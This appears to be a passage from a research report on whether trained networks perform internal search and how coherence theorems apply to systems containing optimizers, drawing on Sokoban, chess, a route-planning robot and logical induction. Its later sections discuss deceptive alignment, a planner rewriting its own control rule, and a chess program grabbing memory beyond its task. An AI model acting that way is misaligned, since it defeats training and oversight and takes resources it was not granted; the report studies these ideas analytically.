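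They then compared two ways of predicting a model's choice from its tree. One used the whole tree and assumed best play by both sides. The other scored only the position right after each candidate move. Suppose a model writes that move A makes three in a row but lets the opponent win, while move B looks dull but is safe. The first method predicts B, and the second predicts A. The second method predicted the choices better for every model they could test. When only one method was right, the second was right in 1,236 cases and the first in 512. Deleting paragraphs from the reasoning also suggested that the shallow parts mattered most.

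The models compare alternatives in writing, so they do search, but only shallowly. Much of the deeper analysis seems to have little effect on the move they choose. Chen and colleagues used a formula originally developed for people to infer how the models evaluate positions, which might make the models look more short-sighted than they are. The study also leaves out models whose developers reveal only summaries of the models' reasoning, and it doesn't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

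A model can even write a nonsensical plan and still choose an optimal move. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to play tic-tac-toe. In one position, the model wrote that its move would force a win by making the opponent block in the centre. The opponent already held the centre and threatened to complete a line through each of the two remaining squares, so the model would lose whatever it did. In another position, the model described a board with six empty squares as having only one. Both of its moves were optimal, but that doesn't show much skill, because the two available moves were equally good in the first position and four of the six were optimal in the second. The paper explains the model's behaviour as a response to patterns in the prompt. Its evidence comes from the model's internal activity, because the written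 reasoning can't show whether this explanation is right.

A program around the model can make the search more dependable. It can sample several solutions from the model, test each one, and keep the best, or divide the attempts among a team of agents. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of finding a correct proof, and a program can check proofs reliably. If 20 agents try independently, at least one succeeds 88% of the time. The team as a whole performs internal optimization by this report's definition, even if every agent just writes down its first idea.

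In such a team, we can find the search and its criterion without a probe. The criterion is a test or a written instruction, and changing it redirects the whole search at once, as changing the final scores does for the tree search in the number game. But the models still determine which candidates the team considers. Without a reliable test, they also have to judge the results, and we again have to find out how they do so.

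Search outside a network can also change what the network learns. Sandmann and colleagues compare reasoning models to Leela, whose network learns from the results of Leela's tree search. A reasoning model explores many chains of thought, and reinforcement learning trains it on those that succeeded. Later versions may reach the same answers with less exploration, either by memorizing responses or by learning to look ahead internally.

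### Which conditions led to search

The Sokoban results fit the theoretical expectation that varied problems favour search. Guez and colleagues generated 900,000 training levels, so a network could not memorize what to do in each. When they used only 10,000, a small network did 33.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, and a larger one did 6.5 points worse. But they measured only scores, so we don't know whether the networks trained on fewer levels planned less or planned badly.

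The network's design mattered too. A network with a similar memory that was not laid out like the grid solved only 74% of levels, and a simpler version of it gained nothing from extra thinking time. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that even a version with one layer and one update per move formed plans, but only short-term ones. Memory doesn't seem to be essential, though, because Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a network that carries nothing over from one move to the next. Guez and colleagues had found that a network of that type solved 96% of levels.

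Chess has enormous variety, but it is less informative than Sokoban about what causes search to develop. Leela's network trained on the results of a tree search, so its look-ahead may have developed because it was imitating a searcher, whereas the Sokoban network had no planner to imitate. Tic-tac-toe has little variety and requires no search, and the language model trained on it apparently learned to respond to patterns. Learning to predict text was enough to produce planned rhymes, at least in larger language models, but the evidence that these models compare alternatives is much weaker.

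Varied problems, mistakes with serious consequences and enough repeated computation therefore seem to favour internal search. But researchers mostly looked for it where they already expected planning, and these studies don't vary one condition at a time while measuring the search itself. A much better test would be to train the same network on 1,000, 10,000 and 900,000 Sokoban levels and compare its internal plans.

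## Applying the theorems to a system that contains an optimizer

Leela's chess network can find the right move by looking ahead and then play a different one, so its look-ahead may be faultless when its choice is not. Before asking whether such a system is coherent, we have to decide whether we mean the choices of the whole system, of a search inside it, or of the process that selected it, because the answer can differ among them.

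### A perfect planner that drives in circles

A hypothetical robot moves between a market, a station and a library. Its route planner compares the routes to a given destination and always returns the shortest. Another part sets the destination by a fixed rule that depends on where the robot is. Driving costs 10 cents a kilometre.

| Robot's position | Destination under the rule | Shortest route | Cost |
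|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Station | 2 km | 20 cents |
| Station | Library | 3 km | 30 cents |
| Library | Market | 4 km | 40 cents |

After three trips the robot is back at the market and 90 cents poorer. If only its final position and its money matter, staying at the market would have been better, so its strategy is dominated. Let u(x) be the value, in cents, of being at place x. The first trip is worth its cost only if u(station) is at least u(market) + 20, the second only if u(library) is at least u(station) + 30, and the third only if u(market) is at least u(library) + 40. Together these conditions imply that u(market) is at least u(market) + 90, which is impossible.

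The planner made no mistakes. For each destination, its choices maximize a utility function that rewards arriving and subtracts the cost of the trip. The problem is that the robot has three such functions and uses them one at a time, whereas the members of Wentworth's committee all vote on every trade. A better planner would not help. If a worse planner finds routes that add up to 12 km instead of 9, and the robot drives 36 km a day, it spends $3.60 with either planner but completes three laps with the worse one and four with the perfect one.

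Whether the robot is incoherent depends on what we count as an outcome, since a bus that drives the same loop and collects fares wastes nothing. Shah's construction implies that a utility function over whole histories would fit the robot too.

The move table in the number game is the opposite case, because it plays perfectly but contains no optimizer. Both examples bear on the question Hubinger and colleagues left open about search and coherent objectives. The robot suggests that search isn't sufficient for coherent behaviour, and the table suggests that it isn't necessary.

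The selection process can give yet another answer. Suppose a company builds many robots and keeps those that drive the farthest. This criterion ranks the robots consistently, and the robot that drives in circles ranks highly. If the company instead penalized fuel use and rewarded only the final position, it would discard that robot, even though the robot's planner would be just as good in both cases.

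### The training objective and the search objective

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the *base objective*, the criterion that training uses to select a system, from the mesa-objective, which the system's own search uses. In their example, an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. During training, an agent that searches for doors and an agent that searches for red things earn the same reward. In a new maze with a blue door and some red objects, the second agent goes to the red objects.

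Both agents could satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. One utility function gives 1 to doors and the other gives 1 to red things, and the theorems allow any assignment of utilities. Testing the second agent for circular preferences would therefore not reveal the problem. If anything, the agent's skill at planning makes the problem worse, because a poor planner might reach the blue door by accident.

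*Inner alignment* is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. *Outer alignment* concerns the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intended. If they wanted the agent to leave the building but also rewarded it for reaching cupboards, even an agent that pursued the reward faithfully might end up in a cupboard.

Hubinger and colleagues compare the inner problem to human evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who plan to avoid having children. Similarly, after training, a mesa-optimizer's actions depend on the mesa-objective and no longer on the base objective.

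Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" to mean the network itself, not a small agent inside it. A system can search without having one stable mesa-objective. For example, the criterion used by the driving robot's planner changes at every stop, so there may be no single objective to compare with the one used in training.

### Whether a goal-directed part takes over

Responding to Shah's post, one commenter argued that if an AI is even partly goal-directed, that part will tend to eliminate behaviour that isn't goal-directed. The commenter wondered whether a theorem could establish how little goal-directedness is enough for this to happen, but nobody in the exchange offered a proof. Shah thought the idea seemed right, but that a proof would need some assumption about the rest of the AI. He also suggested defining goal-directed behaviour as behaviour that tends to grow and outcompete other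 behaviour. That would make the claim nearly true by definition, and we would still have to find out which systems fit the definition.

The robot example shows how much the claim assumes. The robot's planner works from a map of roads, and the rule that sets destinations isn't on the map. Suppose the planner could also consider rewriting that rule to make the current destination permanent. If its task is to get from the market to the station by the shortest route, rewriting the rule doesn't shorten the trip, so the planner has no reason to do it. But if its task is to spend as much of the next week as possible at the station, the planner will rewrite the rule, and the robot will drive to the station and stay there.

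The robot has stopped wasting money, as the commenter would have predicted. But it settled at the station only because it was at the market when the new action became available. If it had been at the library, it would have settled at the market. A takeover may make the whole system coherent, but coherence doesn't determine which goal the system ends up pursuing.

For this to happen, the search needed a goal that lasted beyond the current trip, a model that included the rest of the robot, and a way to change the rest of the robot. Omohundro assumes that his self-improving machines have all three. Most trained networks can't edit their own weights, but a network might influence them indirectly. In what Hubinger and colleagues call *deceptive alignment*, a mesa-optimizer pursues the base objective during training only as a means to its own objective. If this earns it high scores, training puts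 little pressure on it to change. The mesa-optimizer would need a model of the training process, which is much more than the map of roads that the route search uses.

Parts of a network might also compete for influence during training, which strengthens whichever parts raise the score, whether or not they involve search. Search had not taken over in Leela's network, where later layers could still override it.

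Training can also remove waste without any part of the system taking control of the rest. *Agency and Coherence* quotes Yudkowsky on an agent that trades five apples for something on Monday, trades it for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. An outer optimizer that penalizes the lost apple can adjust each habit until they are consistent. Yudkowsky compared the result to a person doing a long calculation that ends in a true statement about numbers, although no part of the person's mind checks every step against all the numbers. Similarly, training that penalized the robot for using fuel could replace the rule and leave the planner unchanged.

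The whole system may even acquire resources that its search doesn't represent. Another commenter on Shah's post imagined a chess program that learns how widely to search. Searching very widely early in a game might use up the computer's memory, and the operating system might then shut down other programs to free some. With more memory, the chess program could search better for the rest of the game and win more often. Training would then reinforce the wide early search, even though the search considers only chess moves.

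### Knowing everything that follows

The robot's planner used no resources to find the shortest route. The theorems similarly assume that an agent knows every consequence of its beliefs without working anything out, which is called *logical omniscience*. A system that needs to search doesn't know all these consequences in advance. In the number game, the rules and the scores already determine the best move from 23, but the tree search follows more than a million sequences to find it.

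*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from arithmetic. Probability theory requires us to be at least as sure of a claim as of anything that implies it, so we would have to be as sure of this digit as we are that 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit can sensibly give the claim a probability of 10%, but they are incoherent by this standard. Anyone who has calculated it can make a riskless profit by betting against them.

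Logical omniscience can also lead to contradictions. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) consider an agent that can take 50 cents or a box. The box contains $1 if the agent's program takes the 50 cents on this problem, and nothing otherwise. The box is then the better choice if the agent knows it will take the 50 cents, and the worse choice if it knows it will take the box. A deterministic agent therefore can't both know what it will do and choose the best option.

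### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed comparing programs instead of actions. A perfectly rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility at every moment, however much computation that requires. A *bounded-optimal* agent instead runs the best program for its machine. If V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of running program l on machine M in a set of environments E, the best program is

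l* = the program l with the highest V(l, M, E), among all programs that M can run.

Slowness lowers this value. A chess program that searched every line to the end of the game would choose perfect moves but lose on time. Having the program first work out which calculations are worth doing wouldn't help if that took even longer. But at least one of the programs that fit on the computer must get the best average results, so a bounded-optimal program exists even when no program can play perfectly in the time allowed.

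Russell and Subramanian give an example with three decision rules, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce actions with expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 10 seconds. When a signal marks the deadline, the agent takes the action from the best rule it has finished running.

| Program | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 2-second rule | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
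| 5-second rule | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| 7-second rule | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| 2-second rule, then 5-second rule | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| 2-second rule, then 7-second rule | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.21 |

No program has an expected reward above 0.25, and none that reaches 0.25 ever finishes running the rule that gives the best actions. On a machine twice as fast, the slowest rule takes 3.5 seconds and has an expected reward of 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455, which no other program beats. The agent should therefore act differently after a hardware upgrade, even though its utility function and environment haven't changed.

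A bounded-optimal program may choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Suppose a machine has one second to choose between two pizzas, and each pizza's value is the sum of three ratings.

| Pizza | Crust | Sauce | Topping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onion | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Pineapple | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The machine is too slow to add up the ratings in time, but it can count which of two pizzas wins on more of them. It then chooses onion over pineapple, pineapple over mushroom, and mushroom over onion, each by two ratings to one. Someone could exploit this cycle by repeatedly charging it a penny to trade one pizza for another. But counting is bounded-optimal if such offers are rare, counting usually picks the better pizza, and no other program that is fast enough does better on average.

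Expected utility is still the standard for comparing programs. A designer who picks the program with the highest expected utility meets the theorems' conditions, even if the program itself does not. Russell and Subramanian also point out that the program need not represent the utility function.

In economics, Camara (2021) similarly concluded in *Computationally Tractable Choice* that a decision-maker with limited computing power can be objectively better off using rules of thumb that look irrational to an observer. Camara also showed that choices that are both computationally feasible and consistent with the expected-utility axioms look like forms of *choice bracketing*, in which people separate decisions they could have considered together. To be coherent, a limited agent may therefore have to ignore how its decisions affect one another, which may leave it worse off.

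### Beliefs that a fast trader can't exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues stayed closer to the Dutch book argument, but limited who may exploit the reasoner. They treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices. If it gives a mathematical statement a probability of 50%, anyone can buy or sell a share for 50 cents, and the share pays $1 if the statement is true. As a slow process proves theorems day by day, the reasoner revises its prices.

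A *trader* is a strategy for buying and selling these shares whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses do not. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner that no such trader can exploit.

For example, suppose a reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day. A trader can buy one share a day and, once the proof appears, make 50 cents on every new share, indefinitely. A trader can sometimes profit without knowing which statements are true. If someone has proved that at least one of two statements is true, and the statements are priced at 20 and 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10.

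Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that meets this standard. If no fast method can predict remote digits of π, it gives a probability of about 10% to such a digit being a 7. In the limit, its probabilities become fully coherent. It can also price statements about its own prices, such as "the price of this statement is below 50 cents today". If traders could buy this statement at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other, no price would balance their orders. The algorithm requires orders to vary continuously with the price, so a balancing price always exists.

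The standard for a logical inductor is much weaker than immunity to Dutch books. A logical inductor may lose $1,000 to a trader on the first day, as long as the trader's total winnings stay below some limit. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory does not provide useful estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task, or an upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do.

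The theory also doesn't cover how to choose actions. A logical inductor has probabilities but no preferences, and it can't direct its effort towards the statements that matter for a decision. An agent that used these probabilities to compare its options would also have to consider what would happen if it took an action that it won't take. For a deterministic program, that is like asking what would follow if a proven theorem were false. Garrabrant and colleagues thought a logical inductor might answer such questions sensibly, but they couldn't guarantee it.

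Oesterheld and colleagues applied a similar approach to choices. Their agent faces one decision after another, and each time it picks an option and estimates its reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its advice. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall further and further short of the promises.

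Suppose that in each round the agent can take a sure payment of x dollars, where x varies, or a ticket that pays $1 if a certain remote binary digit of π is 1. Following the hypothesis "take the payment and expect x" always earns x, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least x. If the digits are unpredictable, following "take the ticket and expect 49 cents" earns at least 49 cents on average, and the same holds for any figure below 50 cents. The estimates must therefore also approach at least 50 cents. Since the agent can't keep overestimating, it has to earn what it estimates. It can do that only by almost always taking the ticket when x is below 50 cents and the payment when x is above. In the problem with the box, it learns to take the 50 cents and to expect 50 cents.

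These agents avoid Dutch books in the limit, but they learn to maximize only the reward from the current decision. In the number game, the first nine moves earn nothing, so such an agent would have no reason to prefer one move to another until the tenth. We could instead treat each sequence of ten moves as a single option. The agent would then choose among 1,048,576 options, and one of its hypotheses would have to do the planning.
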